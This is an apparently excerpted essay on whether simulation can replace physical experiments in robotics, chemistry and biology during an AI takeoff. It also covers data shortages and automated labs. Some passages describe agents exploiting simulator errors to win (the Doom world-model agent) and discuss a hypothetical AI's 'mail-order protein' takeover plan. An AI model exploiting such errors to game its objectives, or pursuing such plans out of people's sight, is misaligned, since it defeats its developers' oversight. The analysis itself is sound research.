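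The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a skill learned in simulation is used in the physical world. It is much larger for some tasks than for others. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he writes that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but is "notoriously unreliable" for robots that handle objects.

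Aljalbout and colleagues list many causes of the gap, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on grasping with robot hands, describes several of the same ones. These are the most important for handling objects:

| Cause | What simulators often assume | What happens in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid, simplified shapes touch at a few points | Surfaces give way slightly, and the grip depends on their exact shape |
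| Friction | A simple formula with fixed values | Friction changes with speed, wear and tiny variations in the surface |
| Soft objects | Objects keep their shape | Cloth folds, stretches and catches on itself |
| Sensors | Exact positions, or simple random errors | Errors depend on light, movement and material |
| Motors | Motors respond instantly and exactly | Motors respond late, gears have slack, and a low battery weakens the robot |

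Most of these problems affect walking too. But a walking robot touches its surroundings mainly with its feet, and its designers know the shape and weight of every part of the robot. Rudin and colleagues needed to simulate collisions only for the feet, lower legs, knees and body. If a foot slips by a centimetre, the robot can usually correct with the next step.

A robot hand has to handle objects its designers have never measured, and it often gets only one chance. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

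Better measurements don't always help. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block that is hard to move across a table. The block may be heavy, the table may be rough, or both. Many combinations of weight and friction would produce the same movement, so the push doesn't reveal which one to use in the simulator. Lifting the block would reveal its weight, but that is another experiment on the real block.

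Cloth is particularly difficult to simulate. Most robot grippers have no sense of touch, so they close with nearly full force to avoid dropping things. *SimWeaver* (2026), a paper on handling fabrics, explains that this leaves very little room for several layers of cloth between the jaws. The simulator has to work out how the layers press on each other and on the gripper. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), many simulators save computing time by simplifying contact and taking larger time steps. The resulting movements can look right on a screen even though a real robot couldn't reproduce them.

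Goldberg says researchers agree that physically accurate simulation of handling is a "Grand Challenge". But robots may be able to learn many tasks without it. *SimWeaver* made its simulator less realistic by switching off collisions between layers of cloth close to the gripper, and found no measurable loss when the skill was moved to a real robot. *Closing the Reality Gap* describes grasping skills that moved from simulation to a real hand without practice on the hardware.

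Aljalbout and colleagues also cite evidence that a model that is accurate mainly where the robot performs well can be better for control than one that is equally accurate everywhere. For example, a towel-folding robot has much more use for accurate predictions of how a towel behaves when folded properly than of how it behaves when thrown.

### Worlds made from recordings

Writing rules to simulate everything in an ordinary kitchen would take an enormous amount of work. Developers can instead simulate it with a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next.

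*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a system called Dreamer 4. One network compresses each video frame into a set of numbers. A second network learns to predict the frames that follow from those numbers and the actions somebody took. The developers then train the system to choose actions and to estimate how well it is doing at its task.

After that, the system practises inside its own predictions. It chooses an action, predicts the result, and adjusts itself to favour actions that lead to success. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of play, without practising in the game itself, though it rarely succeeded.

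Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a scene from a description and let the user move around in it. Genie 2, released in late 2024, couldn't run in real time and remembered what was out of view for only about ten seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3*, Google DeepMind's August 2025 announcement of the next version, reports that it runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for a few minutes. TechSpot later reported that Google, in a talk to game developers, said it stays consistent for around a minute.

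Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. This suggests one minute was a more realistic figure for Genie 3 than "a few" minutes.

World models lose consistency as mistakes accumulate, because each frame depends on earlier ones. Suppose one frame in a thousand introduces a mistake that stays in the scene. At 24 frames per second, a one-minute scene has a 24% chance of containing no mistakes, and a two-minute scene has only a 6% chance. For an hour-long scene to have a 50% chance, the error rate would have to fall to about one frame in 125,000.

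A world model that runs in real time also gives no speed advantage unless developers run many copies, and each copy needs a lot of computing power. In January 2026, the Japanese site Mynavi News reported that Google limited Genie 3 sessions to 60 seconds because generating a world in real time takes so much computing. By contrast, Rudin and colleagues simulated all 4,096 of their robots on one chip. For now, developers must choose between a simulator with crude rules that needs little computing and one that covers far more of the world but needs much more. Dreamer 4's designers tried to reduce the computing required by having the model predict each frame in only a few passes through the network.

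There is little evidence so far that the Genie models improve real robots. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, split robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, with the aim of rehearsing tasks before a robot tried them. The article reports no measured improvement on a real robot. Two minutes of simulation is long enough to rehearse picking up a cup, but not cleaning a kitchen.

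### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Practice in a flawed simulator can make performance worse. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, including moves that work only because of an error in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a robot trained this way can be dangerous to itself and to people nearby.

In a 2018 paper, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of a simple version of the computer game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. Then they trained an agent entirely inside the world model. The agent found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all, and it could make fireballs disappear as they formed.

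With the world model at its most predictable setting, the agent survived inside it for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the actual game it survived for 193, fewer than the 210 that a player moving at random lasted.

Ha and Schmidhuber improved the result by making the world model's predictions more random, so that the agent couldn't rely on the model's errors. At the best setting, the agent's score in the world model fell to 918, but its score in the actual game rose to 1,092. They had to use the actual game to find the best setting, because the setting with the highest score in the world model had the lowest score in the actual game.

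Errors in simulators are a problem for a takeoff because a more capable AI would probably be better at finding them. A simulator good enough to train today's robots may not be good enough to train their successors, in which case people or AI systems would have to check it against reality again and correct it.

### Can a simulated world teach anything new?

A sceptic could object that a world model contains only information from the recordings it was trained on, so an AI practising inside it can't learn anything about the world that wasn't already in those recordings.

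Practising in a world model can still produce new skills. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, but AlphaZero needed millions of games to learn to find them. Similarly, recordings of people carrying full cups and of a robot arm moving empty ones may contain enough information to work out how the arm should carry a full cup. An AI could learn to do this by practising in the world model, even if nobody has recorded a robot arm carrying a full cup.

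The objection is much stronger when two different worlds would produce the same recordings. A closed milk carton looks the same on film whether it is full or empty. If a world model was trained only on footage of the carton standing on a table, its estimate of the weight is a guess. A million simulated attempts to lift the carton would only reuse that guess, while lifting the real carton once would show whether it is full.

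A robot can sometimes do that kind of experiment while it works. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method called rapid motor adaptation, in which a robot practises under many simulated conditions and learns to recognize them from how its body moves. The robot doesn't need to know the carton's weight in advance, because it can adjust its grip as it starts to lift. Somebody still has to include a suitable range of weights in the simulator, and the method can't prepare a robot for a kind of problem that never occurs there.

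Aljalbout and colleagues also say that world models often do badly in environments unlike those in the recordings they were trained on. An AI that wanted to develop a new kind of machine would soon have this problem, because there would be no recordings of that machine. It could use the laws of physics instead, as simulations of molecules do, but only where it has enough computing power to calculate their consequences.

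### How much robot data is missing?

Developers trained language models on text and pictures that people had already put on the internet. Goldberg cites an estimate that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view it all. To train robots, developers need video paired with a record of the commands that moved the robot, which hardly exists on the internet. He put the largest collection of such data at about one year's worth, which many people gathered in less than a year by operating robots by remote control. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots as developers used for language models.

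He expects the rate to rise, so he doesn't mean this as a forecast. If the total doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. If 100,000 robots worked around the clock, they would collect that much in one year. Robots can mostly collect data in parallel, so having more of them speeds up the work, but they have to be built first.

The comparison with reading is also rough, because a year of robot video may teach a model more or less than a year of reading, and nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Developers can start with a model that has already learned from the internet. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, thinks this isn't enough and that robots also need sensors for force, motion and touch.

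YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking things. Goldberg doubts that this footage can fill the gap soon, because software can't yet recover the exact movements of hands and objects from two-dimensional video. Video also doesn't show how hard someone is squeezing an object.

In May 2025, six roboticists debated whether data will solve robotics. Tedrake and Daniela Rus argued that it will. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes them. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program by hand.

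Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that robots will continue to need mathematical models of how things move. Billard pointed out that real data is scarce, simulations are limited, and physical tasks vary endlessly. Kaelbling warned that systems without such models may work "until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg preferred to combine models with data. The summary includes no other estimate of how much data robots need, so the debate did little to test Goldberg's number. Tedrake argued for data but said that solving robotics may take decades.

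Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work before they can do everything. Engineers program the parts of a job they understand, the robot learns the rest, and its work produces data for the next version. In four years, Ambi's machines have collected 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million packages, about seven seconds of data per package. Waymo's robot taxis collect driving data in a similar way.

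Those 22 years are far more than the one year in the largest general collection, but they come from a narrow range of jobs. A machine that has sorted 100 million packages has had almost no practice handling eggs. Goldberg hopes that robots will gradually move from each job to similar ones, as Ambi's did when they went from sorting packages to stacking them. For that to work, a robot must already be good enough at each new job for somebody to want to use it.

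## Can chemistry and biology be simulated instead of tested?

In simulations, roboticists have to guess how rough a table is, but chemists can start from Schrödinger's equation, which dates from 1926 and describes how electrons behave around atomic nuclei. In principle, nearly all of chemistry follows from it, including which molecules form and how fast they react. Living things consist of molecules, so an AI with a large enough computer might in principle be able to simulate biology too, instead of running laboratory experiments.

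An AI could look up the Schrödinger equation instantly, but solving it exactly for anything larger than a few atoms would take far longer than the experiment the calculation was supposed to replace.

### What an exact answer costs

An electron has no single definite position, so physicists describe it with a number for every place where it might be. Electrons affect each other, so a full description of several electrons needs a number for every combination of places. On a grid with $K$ points in each direction, describing $N$ electrons takes $K^{3N}$ numbers.

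On a grid with ten points in each direction, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers and describing two takes a million. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons, which take $10^{84}$ numbers to describe, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer with 1,000 times as much memory could handle only one more electron.

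Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, or DFT, which works with the density of electrons at each point instead of every combination of their positions. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. But nobody knows the exact formula for the part of the energy that comes from electrons avoiding each other, so chemists have to estimate it.

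| Method | Main simplification | Cost of doubling the system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution on a grid | Only the spacing of the grid | The cost is squared |
| Coupled cluster, a standard of accuracy for small molecules | Leaves out most of the ways in which many electrons move together | 128 times ($N^7$) |
| GW, used for solids | Estimates how electrons screen each other | 16 times ($N^4$) |
| DFT | Estimates part of the energy from the density | 8 times ($N^3$) |
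| Learned force field | Imitates quantum calculations | About 2 times |
| Classical force field | Treats atoms as balls joined by springs | About 2 times |

The last two methods calculate the forces between atoms without calculating what the electrons do. Comparing every atom with every other would make the amount of computation grow with the square of the number of atoms. *Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads* (De Alwis, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs avoid this by using a cutoff distance, so that the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

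### A millisecond takes 500 billion steps

Chemists use molecular dynamics to simulate how a protein moves. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Much longer steps would skip over the vibrations of the chemical bonds and make the simulation go wrong.

Many proteins take a millisecond or more to fold or change shape. Simulating one millisecond in steps of two femtoseconds takes 500 billion steps, so a computer that does 1,000 steps a second would need about 16 years. The steps have to be computed in order, because each starts from the atoms' positions at the end of the previous one.

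Adding processors lets chemists simulate more atoms but hardly any more time, because the processors have to exchange data after every step. *Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) collected record simulation speeds since 1964 and found that those on ordinary hardware have barely improved since about 2010. Specialized hardware has done much better. Anton 3, a supercomputer built only for molecular dynamics, reaches 980,000 steps a second with 24,000 atoms. Perez and colleagues reached 1.144 million steps a second with 200,000 metal atoms on a Cerebras chip the size of a dinner plate.

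| Hardware and force field | Atoms | Time to simulate a millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional hardware, classical | 82,000 | 4 years |
| Anton 3, classical | 1 million | 10 days |
| Anton 3, classical | 24,000 | 6 days |
| Cerebras chip, classical | 200,000 | 5 days |
| One graphics chip, learned (2025) | 10,000 | about 7,600 years |

The first row uses a speed that De Alwis and colleagues cite, and the second uses one from *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021). Anton 3 would still take about 16 years to simulate one full second of just 24,000 atoms. Few researchers have such a machine. PSC, the Pittsburgh supercomputing centre that runs one, says Anton 3 is the only resource open to the research community that can simulate several million atoms at a rate of microseconds of simulated time per day.

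The standard classical force fields for proteins also can't simulate chemical reactions, in which bonds break and form, because they use a fixed list of which atoms are joined together.

### Teaching a network to imitate quantum mechanics

The last row of the table comes from *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), which tested several learned force fields. These are neural networks that predict the results of quantum calculations from the positions of the atoms. They are much slower than classical force fields, but many can simulate reactions.

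To train such a network, developers first run DFT on many small groups of atoms. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million such calculations, which took billions of hours of processor time. No group has more than 350 atoms, but the force on an atom depends mostly on its neighbours, so a trained network can be useful for much larger systems.

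*Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis using a machine learned potential* (Gao, Shayesteh Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) used a network trained on this collection to simulate whole enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things. Each simulation included the surrounding water and had up to 54,000 atoms. Chemists usually apply quantum mechanics only to the part of the enzyme where the reaction happens, and the answer can depend on where they draw the boundary. Gao and colleagues needed no boundary, and their simulations ran about 1,000 times faster.

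For one enzyme, Gao and colleagues calculated an energy barrier of 75 kilojoules per mole for the reaction, compared with a measured 64. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the barrier, so this error makes the predicted rate about 75 times too low. They trace most of the error to density functional theory (DFT), which their neural network was trained to reproduce. Their calculated barrier without the enzyme was also too high, so the errors partly cancelled when they predicted how much the enzyme speeds up the reaction. They predicted 32 million times, and experiments give one to ten million.

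Gao and colleagues also simulated an enzyme that digests plastic in two stages. They found that the first stage was slower and calculated a barrier of 79, close to the measured value of 75. An earlier simulation gave a barrier of 76.5 but found that the second stage was slower. Both simulations roughly match the measurement, so chemists would need a different experiment to find out which stage is slower.

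Learned force fields are quickly getting faster. In *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used one to simulate two billion atoms on 1,024 graphics chips. Their fastest version handles about 12,000 times as many atoms per second as one of the most accurate networks, but its force errors are about three times as large, and the two speeds were measured with different software. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports more than 100 million atom-steps a second on a single chip. For 50,000 atoms, that would be at most about 2,000 steps a second, so simulating a millisecond would still take eight years.

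Speed is also useless if the simulation is unstable. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) compared five networks on a tiny semiconductor crystal and found that the fastest one couldn't keep the atoms moving in a physically possible way.

Chemists have ways to avoid simulating every step. They can push the atoms over an energy barrier instead of waiting for them to cross it by chance, as Gao and colleagues did. But Perez and colleagues warn that this distorts the natural dynamics, making it unsuitable for studying how a system changes over a long time. A neural network can also learn to simulate longer steps. *Score dynamics* (2023) used steps of ten picoseconds, 5,000 times the usual length, though only for small molecules.

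### Why a faster computer can't see much further ahead

Some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start soon become large ones. Suppose you know the position of a billiard ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre, and each collision makes the error ten times larger. After four collisions the error is ten centimetres, more than the width of a ball, and you can no longer tell what it will hit. If you measured the starting position 1,000 times more precisely, you could predict only three more collisions. In general:

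$$t = \tau \log_{10}\frac{E}{e}$$

Here $t$ is how far ahead you can predict, $\tau$ is the time an error takes to grow tenfold, $e$ is the starting error and $E$ is the largest error you can accept. Each halving of $e$ adds the same short time to $t$. Weather forecasters have gained only about one day of useful forecast per decade, even though they had much better computers and satellites each decade.

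A faster computer can calculate with more precision, but it can't make the measurements it starts from more precise. To simulate how a drug will affect a particular patient, a doctor would need to know far more about the patient's cells than any scan or blood test shows. She could instead simulate thousands of possible patients to estimate how likely each outcome is, but she still wouldn't know which one her patient would have.

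A simulation that predicts only probabilities and averages is often enough. The motion of atoms in a liquid is chaotic, so no simulation can follow a particular molecule's true path for long. But a chemist who wants to know how fast a reaction goes needs an average over trillions of molecules, which chaos hardly affects. Chaos is a bigger problem when a single event decides what happens next, such as one cell among billions turning cancerous.

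### What AlphaFold replaced

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, often within minutes. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured.

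I think AlphaFold is the best evidence that computers can replace experiments. John Jumper, who led the work on it, previously worked at the company that makes Anton, according to The Next Platform. Anton can simulate a protein folding step by step. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating the folding, so it doesn't need to compute the 500 billion steps. This shows that a long simulation isn't always necessary.

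However, AlphaFold learned from experiments. Biologists have shared the protein structures they measure in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and it now holds more than 200,000, according to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). AlphaFold also compares each protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so the comparison gives clues about the protein's shape. Nobody could have trained AlphaFold in 1971, because the structures and sequences it needed had not been measured. A better learner might have managed with fewer structures, but we don't know how many fewer.

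Protein shapes also suit this approach unusually well because biologists had already determined the shapes of thousands of proteins, recorded them in the same format and made them public. An AI would have to find or make a similar collection before it could repeat the success in another field.

### Predicting what a cell will do

Biologists would like a similar program for cells that predicts the effect of switching a gene off or turning it up. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes 200 million possible pairs. Laboratories will never test them all, especially since a pair can have different effects in different types of cell.

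*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models against deliberately simple rules. One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the activity of other genes when the remaining pairs were turned up.

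The simple rule multiplied the effects of changing each gene alone. If turning up gene A doubles a third gene's activity and turning up gene B triples it, the rule predicts that turning up both will make the third gene six times as active. Every model had substantially larger errors than this rule.

The rule can't predict surprises, where two genes together do something that their separate effects don't suggest. These made up about 4% of the possible cases. Finding them would be the main reason to use a complicated model, but none of the models found them better than a rule that always predicts no change.

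Other groups got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that their simple method beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three well-known models across ten datasets.

More recent work is less one-sided. *VCBench* (2026) notes that simple rules can match complex models in some settings, but that deep learning can look better on measures designed to capture what is specific to each gene. The choice of measure matters because many genetic changes may cause the same general response, such as stress. A rule that always predicts the average gets this shared response right, so it can score well without any information about the particular gene. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq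 data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". Even if the newer measures are the right ones, a model that beats the average is still far from replacing the experiment.

In the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the most accurate method was a simple one trained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell. Training on data from millions of cells with unaltered genes added little. This suggests that a model of the cell will need many more experiments in which researchers change a gene and measure the result, though laboratories can run these in parallel.

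### Do approximations put a ceiling on intelligence?

In 2023, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that even a superintelligence faces a mathematical limit on how accurate an answer can be in a given amount of computing time. For some problems, that accuracy may be too low to be useful.

Titotal's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. Chip designers care about it because transistors depend on it. Suppose a simple version of DFT takes one minute for 100 electrons, and the more accurate GW method takes 100 minutes. Then 10,000 electrons would take two years with DFT and 19,000 years with GW. The band gap from simple DFT is often wrong by a factor of two. GW is much more accurate, but in the comparison titotal cites, it is still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. So current methods can't guarantee an error below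 1% for every material, even with years of computing.

In the mail-order protein scenario, Titotal argues, the AI would have to make many predictions that are harder than predicting a band gap, and errors in one would carry over to the next. Titotal puts the chance at over 99% that at least one step is impossible to compute in practice, but admits that the judgements about individual steps are guesses. In that case the AI would need experiments, which take time, go wrong and give people a chance to notice.

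One reader responded by citing AlphaFold, since protein folding had also looked hopelessly complicated. Titotal replied that success on one problem is little evidence of how much room for improvement there is in another. That seems right to me, but today's errors in band gaps don't show how good the best possible method is either. Titotal accepts that nobody knows where the limits are.

A better reply is that a problem can be very hard in general and still have easy cases. An AI looking for a new semiconductor needs only one good material, so it can search among those whose properties it can predict, without having to predict the properties of every material to within 1%.

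Simulations can reduce the number of experiments an AI needs even if they aren't exact. Physicists already use rough calculations to narrow down lists of candidate materials, as titotal points out. Suppose an AI starts with 10,000 candidates and discards 90% of them in each of three rounds, so that it has to make and test only ten. If each round wrongly discards a fifth of the good materials, about half of them survive all three rounds, which is enough if there were several to begin with.

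Titotal also expected machine learning to make such calculations faster without making them more accurate, and the enzyme simulations fit that prediction. But developers could raise the limit on accuracy without any laboratory work by training a network on coupled-cluster calculations, which are more accurate than DFT and feasible for small molecules. I think titotal makes a strong case against complicated plans that have to work the first time, but a much weaker one against an AI that uses rough simulations to choose its experiments.

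### When can a simulation replace the test?

A simulation can replace an experiment if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Do we know the rules, or have enough measurements to learn them?
2. Can we afford the computing, and will it finish before the experiment would?
3. Has somebody compared the predictions with reality in similar cases, and were the errors small enough?

| What we want to know | Rules | Cost | Errors |
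|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a protein with many known relatives | Learned from data | Low | Checked in blind contests, often small |
| Speed of a reaction in an enzyme | Known | Affordable with learned force fields | Checked in a few cases, sometimes large |
| Movement of a protein over a full second | Known roughly | Years, even on Anton 3 | Hardly checked |
| Effect of turning up two genes | Mostly unknown | Low | Checked, no better than simple rules |
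| Effect of a new drug on patients over ten years | Mostly unknown | Nobody knows | Not checked |

How small the error must be depends on the purpose. An error that makes a reaction look 75 times slower than it is would ruin the design of a chemical plant, but it might not matter to someone who only needs to know which of two enzymes is faster.

Kelly's objection still applies to the third question, because checking a simulation takes real experiments. But one set of checks can cover a whole class of cases. After a few hundred blind tests, biologists could trust AlphaFold on millions of similar proteins. Nobody has made a nanomachine from entirely new parts, so there are no similar cases to check a simulation against, and somebody would have to build and test the first ones.

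## How fast can laboratory experiments and clinical trials become?

Some tests have to happen in the physical world, but they don't all have to take as long as they do now. One way to speed up an experiment is to make it smaller.

### Why small experiments are fast

Many laboratory steps consist of waiting for molecules to meet. In still water, other molecules constantly knock a dissolved molecule about in random directions, so most of its movements cancel out. This process is called diffusion, and the time it takes grows with the square of the distance:

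$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{2D}$$

Here $x$ is the distance and $D$ is the diffusion coefficient, about 1,000 square micrometres per second for a small molecule in water. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.

| Distance | Typical time |
|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 14 hours |
| 1 millimetre | 500 seconds |
| 0.1 millimetres | 5 seconds |
| 10 micrometres | 0.05 seconds |

Heat spreads by the same rule, so a small sample also warms and cools faster. The advantage is smaller in practice than in the table, because chemists can stir a large flask.

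PoLARIS, an automated system built by researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes light-emitting crystals in droplets that flow through it. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. Each round took six minutes on average, including the time for instruments to measure the sample and for an algorithm to use the result to choose the next recipe.

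A smaller vessel doesn't speed up cell division, which takes the bacterium *E. coli* about 20 minutes under the best conditions. Growing a million bacteria from one takes 20 divisions, or almost seven hours. If an instrument can detect 32 bacteria, the experimenter needs only five divisions, which take less than two hours. But a more sensitive instrument can't shorten a study of how bacteria evolve over 1,000 generations, which takes about two weeks even at this rate.

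Loosemore and Goertzel take the argument about size further. They expect nanoscale engineering to make many slow processes radically faster, and they describe a cycle in which AI speeds up nanotechnology research and nanotechnology speeds up AI research. Living cells prove that molecular machines can exist, but nobody has built general-purpose ones that could run a laboratory's experiments. So far, engineers have shown only that small channels and droplets speed up mixing, heating and measuring.

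Shrinking an experiment also stops saving time at some point. If mixing takes 500 seconds and the reaction takes 300 seconds, a vessel a hundredth as wide removes nearly all the mixing time. Shrinking it further would save almost nothing, because the reaction would still take 300 seconds.

### How an automated laboratory works

In an automated laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. A well-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes powders such as metal oxides. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it works:

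1. Researchers choose a target compound that quantum calculations predict to be stable.
2. A program trained on published recipes suggests up to five ways to make it, based on similar compounds. Another program chooses the temperature.
3. A robot weighs and mixes the ingredients.
4. A robotic arm loads the mixture into one of four furnaces, which keeps it hot for four hours.
5. After the sample has cooled, another robot grinds it and measures how it scatters X-rays. The pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged.
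6. Software estimates from the pattern which compounds the sample contains.
7. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, an algorithm proposes a new recipe and the loop starts again.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. By the corrected count, it made 36 of its 57 targets, 30 with recipes based on the literature and six only with the feedback loop. The algorithm recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted, so it could skip recipes that would lead to a mixture from an earlier test. This cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80% for some targets.

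Of the 17 targets the A-Lab clearly failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of these samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. They also acknowledge that heating for longer than four hours could have made the products purer. The A-Lab was fast partly because it gave slow reactions little time.

### The dispute over the new materials

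The 2023 paper originally claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 materials was new.

Their main objection concerned the arrangement of atoms. Two metals in a crystal can alternate regularly, like the squares of a chessboard, or occupy the same positions at random. The A-Lab's targets came from calculations that assumed regular arrangements. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably random versions, which chemists already knew. The two versions can scatter X-rays so similarly that the A-Lab's measurement can't distinguish them.

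The A-Lab's researchers published a correction in January 2026, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the software that made the predictions, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. After checking the other 40 claimed successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. The corrected paper also counts partly random versions of a target as successes, so the main objection remains.

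The robots made the samples in 17 days, but the correction took more than two years to appear. Much of that delay was probably the normal slowness of scientific publishing. However, the A-Lab chose its next recipes by interpreting its own X-ray patterns, and an automated laboratory that works this way will base later experiments on any result it misinterprets.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested 36,000 mixtures in six months.

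GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures, each repeated four times, and a program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots usually left the mixtures to react for 20 hours. Then they measured how much of a glowing green protein each mixture produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds, the cost of making the protein had fallen to $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier method.

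GPT-5 had help from the staff. After the third round, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the earlier record. Costs then fell sharply, but all these changes came at once, so the study can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in clearly visible amounts.

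Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, but the project took six months. Even the last three rounds took about 20 days each. Some of that time went on working through dozens of plates per round, and the staff also had to buy ingredients, prepare extracts and fix inaccurate dispensing. With more robots and with supplies ready in advance, the project could have gone much faster before the chemistry limited it.

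The conditions in the quick test also differed from those in which the researchers measured their record. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates, probably because it got less oxygen there. That was the lowest plate yield of the six best mixtures, so a laboratory that relied on the plates alone could easily have discarded it.

### A new reaction in a month

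In October 2026, Google and the company Molecule.one gave an AI system more freedom. They asked it to choose a research direction in chemistry, with only a little guidance. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October | The project started |
| Within three days | The AI proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule to join two common building blocks of drugs |
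| 12 October | It planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted the plan |
| Two days later | The robots started work |
| Six days after that | The AI finished analysing the results |
| 1 November | The team confirmed that the reaction worked with many starting materials |

The first round mostly failed. Chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen, as UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also reports. One experiment without those ingredients worked. The AI and the chemists then replaced the two ingredients and changed other conditions, and 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded. In the final round, six of seven succeeded.

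If the AI had done its initial thinking instantly, the project would have been about three days shorter. Better thinking could have saved more time. If the AI had recognized the bad combination in advance, it might have saved most of the eight days between planning the first round and analysing the results.

People still do much of the work around the robots. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that wrote data into DNA and read it back without errors. It coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through 11,382 operations, but people refilled the supplies and maintained the machines. Piotr Byrski, who runs Molecule.one, told TechCrunch that laboratories are designed around people, so automating one step tends to create a new bottleneck in an adjacent one.

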